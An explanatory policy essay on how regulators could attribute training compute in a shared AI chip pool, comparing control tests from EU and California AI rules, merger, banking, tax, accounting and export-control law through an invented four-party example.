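# Defining Which AI Developers Jointly Control a Frontier Training Compute Pool

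## What a shared training compute pool is and why its controllers matter

A shared training compute pool is a stock of AI chips, at one site or several linked sites, that can serve the same training work and in which more than one party has rights. One party's rights may come from owning shares in the company that owns the chips, another's from lending the money to buy them, another's from running the building, and another's only from a contract for a set number of hours of chip time. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI models, need very large numbers of these chips to train the most capable systems, which policy writers call frontier models.

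Lawmakers have started to attach legal duties to the amount of compute used to train a model. When one company buys and houses its own chips and uses them to train its own models, the compute is clearly that company's. When developers share a pool, whether one of them crosses a legal threshold can depend on how much of the pool a regulator treats as that developer's. Attribution means treating some or all of a pool's compute as belonging to a given developer for the purposes of a rule. Aggregation means adding together the compute, revenue or ownership stakes of separate parties before comparing the total with a threshold. Both depend on a judgement about who controls what. Banking supervisors, merger authorities and accountants already make that judgement about companies, variously considering voting rights, financial interests, actual influence and who gives the instructions.

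### Chips, operations and models

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters to improve its outputs, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point.

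People use "compute" for both the hardware and the work it does, which causes much confusion. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare the operations spent on a task to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), then corresponds to the car's speed. A pool has a speed, but it has no training compute until somebody runs a training job on it, so a regulator cannot compare a pool with a threshold in total operations (FLOP) without knowing how long its chips ran and on what.

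The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to get from the hardware to the number. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them. The formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the chips reach on average. In one of the Commission's worked cases a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip) on H100 chips with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

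The Commission also accepts a second method, which estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data instead of from chip usage. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Under either method, the estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. In a shared pool, the two methods may rely on different companies' records, since the operator knows which chips ran for how long and the developer knows the size of its model and its data. A regulator with access to both sets of records could check one estimate against the other.

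Much of a pool's computing is not training compute, because developers also use the chips to answer users' queries and run experiments. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data that it keeps private, and trains on the best 10, the computing behind all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging the weights (the trained parameters) of earlier models, the computing behind those weights counts too. Safety evaluations do not count, and neither do failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. Multiplying a pool's speed by the seconds in a year would therefore overstate, perhaps badly, the training compute it supplied.

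The pool is also distinct from the company that owns it. It is one of the company's assets, and the people who decide what runs on the chips may work for a different organization. One company can own several pools, or part of one. Pools and models don't correspond one to one either. A single pool may produce many models in a year for competing developers, and one very large training run may be spread over sites with different owners.

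### What present rules count

Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. It tracks performance reasonably well, and Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues recommend compute as a first filter that prompts closer scrutiny. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) caution that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can serve its purpose less well as algorithms improve.

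President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. It also directed the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a computing cluster subject to reporting. This came close to regulating compute pools themselves, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

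The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, went back to the higher figure. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

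The revenue threshold in the last step determines which duties apply. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The civil penalty for breaching these duties, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. The threshold rose late in the legislative process. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version set it at $100 million, and the increase was among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

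The Legislature took affiliates into account only by aggregating revenue across a corporate group. It did not aggregate compute. The 10^26 test applies to a model and to the person who trained it or initiated its training. For a shared pool, that wording leaves open who "initiated" a run when one company orders it, a second operates the chips and a third has agreed to let the job go ahead.

The revenue test is also uncertain. Affiliates are companies linked by control, but the statute doesn't define control or set a percentage of shares or votes that would establish it. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, describes affiliates as "potentially including major investors". If that reading is right, a developer with little revenue of its own could become a large frontier developer because of who bought its shares.

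The European position is no more exact. The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission expects the provider usually to be the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. Regulators must decide case by case. The Commission also suggests that control over a model's weights may be an important factor in a related question, whether the original provider or a later company has modified the model, but it does not mention control over the chips there. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines contains a numeric control test for a shared pool.

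By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's legal definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a person can find out before training starts that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible for any control test too, although "affiliate" is not among the terms to be reviewed.

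### Triggers based on models and triggers based on companies

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a model-based trigger, meaning that legal duties depend on a property of the model. Under an entity-based trigger, they depend on a property of the company, such as its size or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for entity-based triggers.

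Their first complaint is that training compute doesn't account for all of a model's capability. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before it answers and does better the longer it computes at that stage, but none of that computing counts as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though its training almost certainly stayed below 10^26 operations. They also expect the count itself to become harder to define. States might disagree about whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, to try techniques that the developer later abandoned, or to let a model keep learning after release, and developers would have reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

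The Commission and California have since answered some of these questions. The Commission's guidelines, published eleven days after their paper, deal with artificial data and abandoned experiments. California's SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, but doesn't mention artificial data. The same training run could therefore have a lower total under California law than under the Commission's guidelines, the kind of mismatch they predicted. Neither total includes the computing done when a model is used.

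Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending trigger in place of a model threshold. A "covered frontier developer" would be any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test. They argue that such a trigger would need less frequent revision, because the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and that it would avoid burdening small companies. They concede that it could miss dangerous models built by firms behind the frontier if the relevant capabilities spread.

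SB 53, which became law less than three months later, combines the two approaches. The compute threshold determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and group revenue determines how heavy its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan had mentioned roughly this kind of mixed design as a possible intermediate step.

A shared pool creates a different problem for each type of trigger. Under a model-based trigger, a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold no matter who owns the chips, so the dispute is about which party has to carry the duties. Under an entity-based trigger, the amount measured depends on what counts as part of the entity. Suppose a developer spends $700 million a year on its own research and holds a stake in a separate company that spends $500 million on a pool. If the pool company counts as part of the developer, the total is $1.2 billion and the $1 billion trigger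 applies. If it does not, the developer is $300 million below the threshold, even though the models are the same in both cases. Adding the two companies' spending together also risks double counting, because the developer's fees for using the pool may pay for the chips that appear in the pool company's accounts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the regulated unit may sometimes have to be a group of "closely related" entities, and they expect existing legal doctrines to deal with firms that split themselves up in bad faith. But a joint venture formed for ordinary commercial reasons may involve no bad faith. Their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity" and does not define a close relationship. Most of the work in drafting an entity-based trigger is defining which related entities count as one group.

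### An example pool

The following case is invented, with round numbers. A company, the pool company, owns 100,000 AI chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. By the Commission's formula the total is

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The pool has four parties. Developers A and B and an investment fund, Fund D, are the pool company's shareholders. Developer C owns no shares and uses the chips under a contract. Each developer uses its whole share of the capacity for one training run of its own. A voting interest is the share of votes a party can cast on who runs the company or what it does. An economic interest is a party's share of the company's value, profits, losses or assets, whether or not it can vote. A party's voting and economic interests can differ because a company can issue shares that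 carry many votes and little profit, or the reverse.

| Party | Votes | Economic interest | Capacity used | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45% | 20% | 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Developer B | 15% | 50% | 10% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Developer C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 1.87 × 10^26 |
| Fund D | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

Developer A's own share is 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26, but with Developer B's share the total is 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it.

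The example takes the figure of 10^26 from SB 53 but applies it to the compute attributed to a developer. SB 53 itself measures each model separately, so A's and B's runs would not count together under it. Their sum matters under a rule that counts compute by developer. It would also matter if A and B merged the weights of their two models into one, at least under the Commission's way of counting. A is close to the threshold on its own, since another seven days of training at the same rate would take it past 10^26 without B's compute. The example therefore treats the 90 days and the 40% utilisation as fixed.

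## Tests that count votes

Under a voting test, a party controls a company if it holds a stated percentage of the votes or can choose a stated share of the directors. For a shared pool, the test would attribute the compute to whichever developer holds enough votes in the company that owns the chips.

The case for counting votes is that shareholders elect the directors, who appoint managers, approve the budget and authorise the large capacity contracts. The managers then decide which training jobs run and in what order. A party that can choose the directors can therefore replace anyone who schedules the chips against its wishes. It may never have to, because managers usually know what the majority shareholder wants, so an inspector who watched only daily operations could miss this power.

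Votes are also easy to prove. A company keeps a register of its shareholders, and its founding documents set the number of votes each share carries. A developer can use these records to work out its status before a training run, and a regulator can use them to check the answer. This certainty matters most where a breach carries a fine, because it is hard to justify fining a company for misjudging a question on which competent lawyers would disagree. A voting threshold is the usual example of a bright-line test, which is settled by a stated number or fact rather than by a judgement of the whole situation.

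### The 50% line in merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning large mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and to wait before completing the deal. Whether a deal needs notification can depend on the buyer's size. To stop large companies from avoiding notification by buying through a small subsidiary, the FTC's rules measure the whole corporate group, meaning an ultimate parent (an entity that no other entity controls) and everything it controls.

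Under *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions*, a party controls a corporation if it holds 50% or more of the outstanding voting securities, meaning those that carry a vote for directors, or if it has a present contractual power to name 50% or more of the directors. For partnerships and limited liability companies, the rule uses rights to profits and assets instead. A pool company could therefore fall outside the voting test simply because its founders set it up as a partnership or limited liability company.

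The FTC chose 50% in 1978 because the number was objective and easy to administer, and because a majority holder can always direct a company's daily activities. Its first draft had also tried to identify working control however it arose. The FTC dropped that part after commenters objected that two observers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, with fines of up to $10,000 a day at stake. In a Federal Register (1987) notice amending the rule, the FTC conceded that the 50% requirement "understates actual control of many corporations", but defended it as clear and easily determinable.

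Once a party has enough votes to count as a controller, all of the company's assets count towards that party's size, including the part that economically belongs to other shareholders. The party may then have to report a deal and wait, which is a modest burden. The harm from missing a controller is also modest, because the 1976 Act left the legal standards for judging mergers unchanged. The authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report.

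A compute rule may have no such fallback. If no developer controls a pool, its compute may count towards no developer's total, and the duties that depend on that total never arise. The same 50% threshold would then leave a wider gap than it does in merger law.

### The 25% lines in banking and investment funds

In 1933, Congress tried a majority test for bank holding companies, which are companies that control banks. The law covered a company that owned more than half of a bank's shares, or more than half of the number voted at the last election of directors. McCabe (1950), then chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, told the Senate in *Proposed Legislation Regarding Bank Holding Companies* that the test had failed. He had seen companies control banks with much smaller holdings, and sometimes with no shares at all.

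McCabe also objected that counting only the shares voted let a holding company make it appear that it did not control a bank. He did not explain how, but one possible method is to raise turnout. A company with 40% of the shares casts more than half of the votes only when turnout is below 80%, so by persuading other shareholders to vote, it could fall outside the definition while still running the bank. Another weakness of the 1933 law was that it applied only to companies that obtained a permit to vote their bank shares. One company abandoned its application after learning what corrections the Board wanted, and continued to control its banks without voting.

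The bill McCabe supported, the U.S. Senate's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1949* (1949), set the line at 15% of the voting shares. Congress did not pass a law until 1956, and by then the figure was 25%, as Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* recounts. The present statute, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, gives a company control of a bank if it

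- owns, controls or has power to vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting securities,
- controls the election of a majority of its directors, or
- exercises a controlling influence over its management or policies, as determined by the Board after a hearing.

The Act does not explain the choice of 25%. McCabe's evidence supports a line below a majority, but not any particular number. He told the senators that the Board had looked for a purely arithmetical definition and could not find an adequate one.

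An industrial company that reached 25% of a bank's voting shares might have to reorganise its whole business, because it would become a bank holding company. Under the U.S. Code, a bank holding company needs the Board's approval before it takes more than 5% of another bank's voting shares, and 12 USC 1843 bars it, with some exceptions, from acquiring voting shares in companies that are not banks. A compute rule that required only a report would burden the holder far less, so a lower threshold would be easier to justify than in banking.

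The Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs mutual funds and similar companies, uses the 25% figure differently. The Act defines control as the power to exercise a controlling influence over a company's management or policies. Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 80a2*, power that comes solely from an official position doesn't count, so a chief executive is not a controller merely by holding the job. The 25% figure creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from stated facts unless the party concerned proves otherwise. In the text that Justia reproduces, the law presumes that an owner of more than 25% of the voting securities has control, and that an owner of 25% or less does not. This definition also gives no reason for the figure.

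Two parties are "affiliated persons" under the U.S. Code if one controls the other or holds as little as 5% of its votes, and the Act restricts dealings between a fund and its affiliated persons. A fund's contract with its investment adviser must also end automatically if the adviser assigns it, and "assignment" includes the transfer of a controlling block of the adviser's own shares. In *Willheim v. Murchison* (1964), the plaintiffs relied on that rule after control of a company changed at its annual meeting. A compute rule could likewise require a new attribution whenever a controlling block in a pool company changes hands, even during a training run.

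The choice between 50% and 25% would also decide who counts as an affiliate under California's SB 53. For example, an investor with $2 billion in revenue might hold 30% of the votes in a developer with $50 million in revenue. A 50% test would count only the developer's $50 million, while a 25% test would count the combined $2.05 billion and put the developer above the $500 million threshold.

### What counts as a vote

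The choice between "50% or more" and "more than 50%" matters when two developers each hold exactly half of a pool company's votes. Both control the company under "50% or more", and neither does under "more than 50%". The FTC chose "50% or more" because each holder can block the other, which it regarded as joint control. Until 1987, its test for the power to name directors required a majority. The FTC changed that to half, reasoning that a company whose two founders each name half the board is in the same position as one whose shares they split evenly.

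Under this choice, each developer in a 50:50 venture would be assigned the full 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of the example pool, so a regulator that added up all developers' totals would count the pool twice. Merger authorities can accept double counting because it only means that two companies file. The wording matters even more at 25%. If four developers each held a quarter of the votes, all four would control the pool company under the banking statute, but the Investment Company Act would presume that none of them did.

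#### Share classes

A voting test has to count votes rather than shares, because companies can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a pool company has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founders' shares with ten votes each, for a total of 190 million votes. A party that owns all the founders' shares has only 10% of the shares but about 53% of the votes, so a test based on shares would miss its control.

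As a further safeguard, the banking statute applies its 25% line to "any class" of voting securities. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-485* (1966) still applied it to "the voting shares". Under the present wording, a party with 2.5 million of the founders' shares crosses the line because it has a quarter of that class, although it has only 13% of the company's votes. A class can carry the right to elect its own directors, so a quarter of it could give a party more influence than its overall percentage suggests.

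#### Options and convertible shares

An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later, and a convertible security can be exchanged for shares. Suppose Developer B, with 15% of the votes in the example pool company, held an option to buy all of Fund D's 40%. Exercising it would raise B to 55%, but under the premerger rules B stays at 15% until then. Although options technically count as voting securities, acquiring securities that carry no present vote is exempt. B may have to notify the authorities before it exercises the option.

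That timing suits merger review, because the authorities get notice before the votes change hands, but it suits a training rule less well. The run in the example lasts 90 days, and B could hold the option throughout and exercise it on day 91. A drafter could count options as already exercised, which would put B at 55% from the start, but D's 40% would then count for both B and D, and many options expire unused. The Federal Reserve's rules for savings and loan holding companies deal with options, warrants and convertible instruments in a separate provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 238.9 Control over securities*, and a compute rule would need an express provision too.

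#### Proxies and voting agreements

A proxy is authority to cast someone else's votes. If Fund D had no interest in running AI chips and gave Developer A a standing proxy, A could cast 85% of the votes without owning any more of the company. The banking statute covers this because "power to vote" is enough. It makes an exception for a company formed solely to take part in a proxy solicitation, a campaign to collect other shareholders' votes. Under *12 CFR 225.9* (2020), the Board can also decide, based on the facts, whether a company controls particular securities.

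The premerger test depends on who "holds" the shares, meaning who beneficially owns them. A stockbroker listed on the register for a customer's shares does not hold them. A might therefore stay at 45%, unless the proxy amounted to a contractual power to name half the board. A mutual promise by A and D to vote the same way is harder to classify, because neither gives its votes to the other. The drafter would have to state whether each then counts as having 85%.

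#### Rights to appoint directors

A shareholder agreement may let a party name directors regardless of its share of the votes. FTC staff add the directors a party can name by contract to those it can elect with its shares. In one case (FTC 1999), Mr. B held a third of the votes and could name a third of the directors by contract. Neither right alone reached half, but the staff agreed that together they gave him control.

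Suppose the example pool company had a board of five and Developer A could name one member by contract. Adding A's 20% of the board to its 45% of the votes gives 65%. A more careful calculation gives A its one seat plus 45% of the other four, which is 2.8 seats out of five, or 56%. Under either calculation A would control the company, although its votes alone do not give it control. But the terms of each agreement matter. According to a 2009 letter to the FTC, the staff concluded that neither of two holders controlled a corporation whose shareholders' agreement gave two classes of stock the right to designate directors.

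#### Chains of companies

Owners often hold votes through intermediate companies, and these rules do not multiply the percentages along the way. If a developer has 60% of a holding company that has 60% of a pool company, it controls both under the premerger rules, even though multiplication gives 36%. This is because the developer holds whatever the companies it controls hold. Banking law has a lower threshold, so control can pass through smaller holdings. A 25% holding is enough to make a company a subsidiary, and shares that a subsidiary owns count as the parent's. A parent with 25% of a company that has 25% of another therefore controls both, although multiplication gives only 6.25%.

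### The example pool by votes

The table below assumes that the pool company is a corporation with one class of shares, and that there are no options, proxies or special rights to appoint directors.

| Party | Votes | Premerger rule (50% or more) | Banking statute (25% or more) | Investment Company Act (more than 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45% | No control | Control | Presumed control |
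| Developer B | 15% | No control | No control on votes alone | Presumed no control |
| Developer C | 0% | No control | No control on votes alone | Presumed no control |
| Fund D | 40% | No control | Control | Presumed control |

With 50% of the votes, no owner controls the pool company, so it is its own ultimate parent. Its 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP therefore count as the pool company's rather than its owners', and the pool company trains no models.

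Under a 25% voting test, Developer A and Fund D both control the pool. If the rule counts all of the pool's compute toward each controller's total, as merger law counts all of a controlled company's assets, A's total rises from the 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP it used to 3.1 × 10^26, more than three times the compute threshold. Fund D has the same total, although it trained nothing. Unless the drafter limits the rule to developers, the fund would have to write safety reports about models it did not train.

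B and C would not count as controlling the pool under either number, although B has half the economic interest and C used 60% of the capacity. SB 53 would cover C anyway, because C's run is the only one in the pool above 10^26 FLOP. But a rule that attributed compute by votes alone would put C's total at zero.

### Minority holders who win every vote

The main objection to a high threshold is that a party can control a company with far less than half the votes. When a company has thousands of small shareholders, most of them don't vote. A holder with 25% of the votes is certain to win an ordinary majority vote if fewer than a third of the other votes are cast, so it may be able to choose the whole board every year.

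Courts and regulators have long accepted that a shareholder can control a company without a majority of its votes. In *Morgan Stanley & Co. v. Securities Exchange Com'n*, a case under the law on public utility holding companies, the court noted that much less than a majority is often enough for control. It saw no reason to contest the legislature's view that 10% might be enough. The block in that case was 20%, the largest in the company. A letter to the FTC describes a Mr. Smith who owned 20% of a company and had substantial control over its direct operations. His lawyers nevertheless read the premerger rules as not counting the company's assets as his.

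The objection is weaker for the pool company than for a large listed developer that might own part of it. A pool company may have only three or four shareholders, all with lawyers and all present at every meeting. In the example, B and D together have 55% and can outvote A. Any two of the three shareholders make a majority, so when all three vote, B's 15% is as useful for forming a majority as A's 45%. If B missed a meeting, A would outvote D by 45 to 40. Veto rights agreed between the shareholders could also change the balance.

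Defenders of voting tests reply that the problem is the threshold, which a legislature can lower. Lowering it helps, since a company can have at most two controllers by votes at a 50% threshold, four at 25%, and ten at 10%. But the lower the threshold, the more of these controllers will be investors with no say in what the chips do.

A presumption reduces that drawback. McCabe's bill would have automatically covered every company with 15%, but exempted any company that could show it had no controlling influence. It also would have let the Board cover a company below 15% after a hearing, subject to court review. The current banking statute has a presumption at the low end of the scale, that a company with less than 5% of any class does not have control, and the Federal Reserve Board (2020) has since added graduated presumptions for holdings in between. Designs like these keep most of the certainty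 of a voting test, because a party well above or below the line knows how it will be treated. Parties near the line may need a ruling before they start training, and a regulator would have to issue it quickly enough to be useful.

Lowering the threshold to 15% would include Developer B, which holds exactly 15% of the votes, but only if the drafter wrote "15% or more". Developer C has no votes, so it would stay outside at any percentage.

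## Tests that count economic interests

An economic test attributes a pool's compute by the parties' economic interests instead of their votes. In the example, it identifies Developer B, which the voting tests missed.

The strongest argument for such a test is that whoever takes the gains and bears the losses has a motive to steer the pool. A party with half of the profits loses 50 cents of every dollar the pool company wastes, so it will care how the managers price capacity, which customers they accept and when they replace old chips. It usually has some means of acting on that motive too, because investors negotiate terms before they contribute money. A developer that put up half the capital and accepted 15% of the votes probably got something in return, perhaps a veto over the budget or first call on spare capacity. A regulator can see the money in the accounts even if it never sees the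 contract with those terms.

Economic interests are also harder to disguise than votes. B could shed votes at almost no cost by exchanging ordinary shares for non-voting shares that pay the same dividends, but to shed economic interest it has to give up profits. If the pool company earned $400 million a year, going from 50% to 24% would cost B $104 million a year, a large sum to give up to avoid a reporting duty.

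A developer can still disguise its economic interest by taking its gain as discounted computing instead of profit. Developer C's 60% of the example pool comes to about 130 million chip-hours over the 90 days, so a discount of $1 an hour would be worth about $130 million to C and would lower the pool company's profit by the same amount. A test that counted only shares in the company would still put C's economic interest at zero.

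### Which interests to count

Under the premerger notification rules, a party controls a partnership or limited liability company if it has a right to 50% or more of the profits or, on dissolution, 50% or more of the assets. Many of these entities have no board of directors to elect. The test is as mechanical as the one for corporations but has the opposite weakness, because it ignores who manages the entity. A general partner that runs a fund every day but has a right to only 20% of its profits and assets does not control it under this test.

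One party can control a company through its share of profits while another controls it through its share of assets on dissolution. Suppose the example pool company were a limited liability company that splits its profits 50:30:20 between B, D and A. Suppose also that if the company closes, Fund D first gets back the $600 million it invested, and the three then share the rest in the same proportions. If $1 billion remains after creditors are paid, D receives $600 million plus 30% of $400 million, or 72% of the total. B then controls the company through profits and D controls it through assets. If $3 billion remains, D's share falls to 44% and only B has control. D loses control once more than $2.1 billion remains, because its share is then below 50%. A pool's chips lose value as newer ones appear, so D could become a controller without any new agreement. A drafter who uses this test therefore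 has to specify the date of the hypothetical dissolution.

Debt is harder to count because a lender shares in losses but not in gains. Suppose the pool company paid $4 billion for its chips and building, with $1 billion from shareholders and $3 billion from a bank. If the assets lose $1 billion in value, the shareholders' stake is wiped out, but the remaining assets still cover the bank's loan in full. The bank would bear any further loss, while any gain would go to the shareholders. A rule that counted all funding at face value would give the bank a 75% interest and B only 12.5%. The loan would therefore put B below a 25% threshold without reducing its share of the profits.

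A guarantee exposes a developer to losses even if it provides no funding. If C guaranteed the pool company's bank loan, it could lose $3 billion on a company in which it owns no shares. C is the most exposed party in the pool if the guarantee is counted at its full amount. But if the chance of default is 5% and a default would leave half of the loan unpaid, C's expected loss is $75 million, far less than B's $500 million of equity. Lawmakers would have to choose which figure to count, and the expected loss depends on a forecast about which accountants could reasonably disagree.

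### Vote or value in tax law

United States tax law has rules for "controlled groups" of corporations. Congress introduced them in 1964 because businesses were splitting into many small corporations, each of which claimed the low tax rate on its first slice of income. A developer that divided its compute among several companies, each below a threshold, would be doing much the same thing.

A parent and its subsidiary form a controlled group if the parent has at least 80% of the subsidiary's voting power or at least 80% of the value of its shares. A parent therefore can't leave the group by giving away votes while it keeps the value. The rules for consolidated returns, which let a group set one company's losses against another's profits, require 80% of both. Congress made consolidation harder to qualify for because it is usually a benefit, and made the controlled-group rules hard to escape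 because they take benefits away. A compute rule also imposes burdens that companies may want to escape, so a test that either votes or value can meet suits it better.

The tax rules also cover companies that have no common parent but share the same few owners. Two corporations form a group if five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts together own more than 50% of the votes or value of each, counting only the smaller of each owner's two percentage stakes. For some purposes these owners must also hold at least 80% of each company. Suppose three people own one pool company in the proportions 50:30:20 and a second in the proportions 20:30:50. The smaller stakes add up to 20 + 30 + 20 = 70%, so the companies form a group. If the proportions were 60:30:10 and 10:30:60, the total would be exactly 50%, and they would not form a group.

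Under this test, two pool companies could count as a single enterprise even if neither owns any of the other. A compute rule would have to count companies among the common owners, because a pool's owners are likely to be developers and funds rather than individuals. It would also need to keep something like the 50% floor, because the same large fund managers hold shares in many competing listed companies, and a low threshold could group rivals together.

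### Power and exposure in accounting

A business must usually include another company's assets and debts in its own accounts if it holds a majority of that company's votes. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in companies it did not control by votes. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, responded with special rules for "variable interest entities". These are mainly companies that have too little equity to operate without further support, or whose shareholders lack the usual power over the business or the usual exposure to its profits and losses. Special-purpose companies that hold AI chips bought mostly with borrowed money may qualify.

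Under the 2003 rules, the party that would absorb most of the entity's expected losses had to include it in its accounts. If no party would absorb most of the losses, the duty fell on whoever would receive most of the expected gains. In 2009 the Board replaced that calculation with a two-part test. A party must now include the entity if it has both power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity. The party must keep reassessing its position as the facts change.

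The revision is some evidence against a purely economic test, since the standard-setters abandoned one. In the example, B has significant exposure, but neither its votes nor any other stated right gives it power over the company's main activities. A has exposure and the largest block of votes, but it cannot outvote the others. On those facts alone, no party would include the pool company in its own accounts.

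The question about power would need different wording in a compute rule. The activities that most affect a pool company's profits might be setting prices and finding the next customer when a contract ends. A compute rule is meant to identify who decides to train a model, and a party could control prices completely without making that decision.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, wrote the most recent of these ownership tests. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them with the goods specified in each entry. Until September 2025, a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from its listed parent could buy freely unless BIS had listed it too. BIS explained in a Federal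 Register (2025) notice that listed organisations could evade the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, which BIS repeatedly had to add to the list through further rules.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed parties hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. It did the same for a separate list of military buyers and for some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. In the National Law Review's example, two listed parties with 30% and 20% of a company reach the threshold together. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to the company, even if the owner under those restrictions has the smaller stake.

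BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which freezes the property of people and companies under sanctions, known as blocked persons. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. Before August 2014, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC had informally advised that such a company was not blocked if each blocked person owned less than half. BIS adopted the threshold largely because exporters already checked for it, and invited comments on whether it should be lower.

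Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for an unlicensed shipment even if they did not know that the rule covered the buyer. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't determine the percentage must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or find an applicable exception. A compute rule could similarly count a pool in full until its owners prove their shares. Establishing ownership would often be easier than in export control, since a developer knows its own holdings and needs to investigate only those of the other parties.

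The test counts ownership, so it misses control by other means. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, reports that BIS confirmed the rule does not cover a company that listed parties control but own less than half of. A listed party could choose most of a company's directors and run its business without bringing it under the rule, as long as listed parties owned less than half. BIS treats a significant minority stake or a shared director as a red flag that calls for further checks. It can also list such a company by name, and a company above the threshold can apply for an exclusion. The rule does not apply to American companies, so a pool company incorporated in the United States would be outside it even if a listed party owned half.

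The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension applied to affiliates of listed parties everywhere, not only in China. Under the Federal Register (2025) notice, the rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. One day before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended their trade truce. As of late November 2026, the rule was due to return in January unless BIS acted again. BIS did not consider the public comments in either suspension, so the suspensions reflect trade bargaining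 rather than a judgment on the 50% test. OFAC's own rule has applied throughout.

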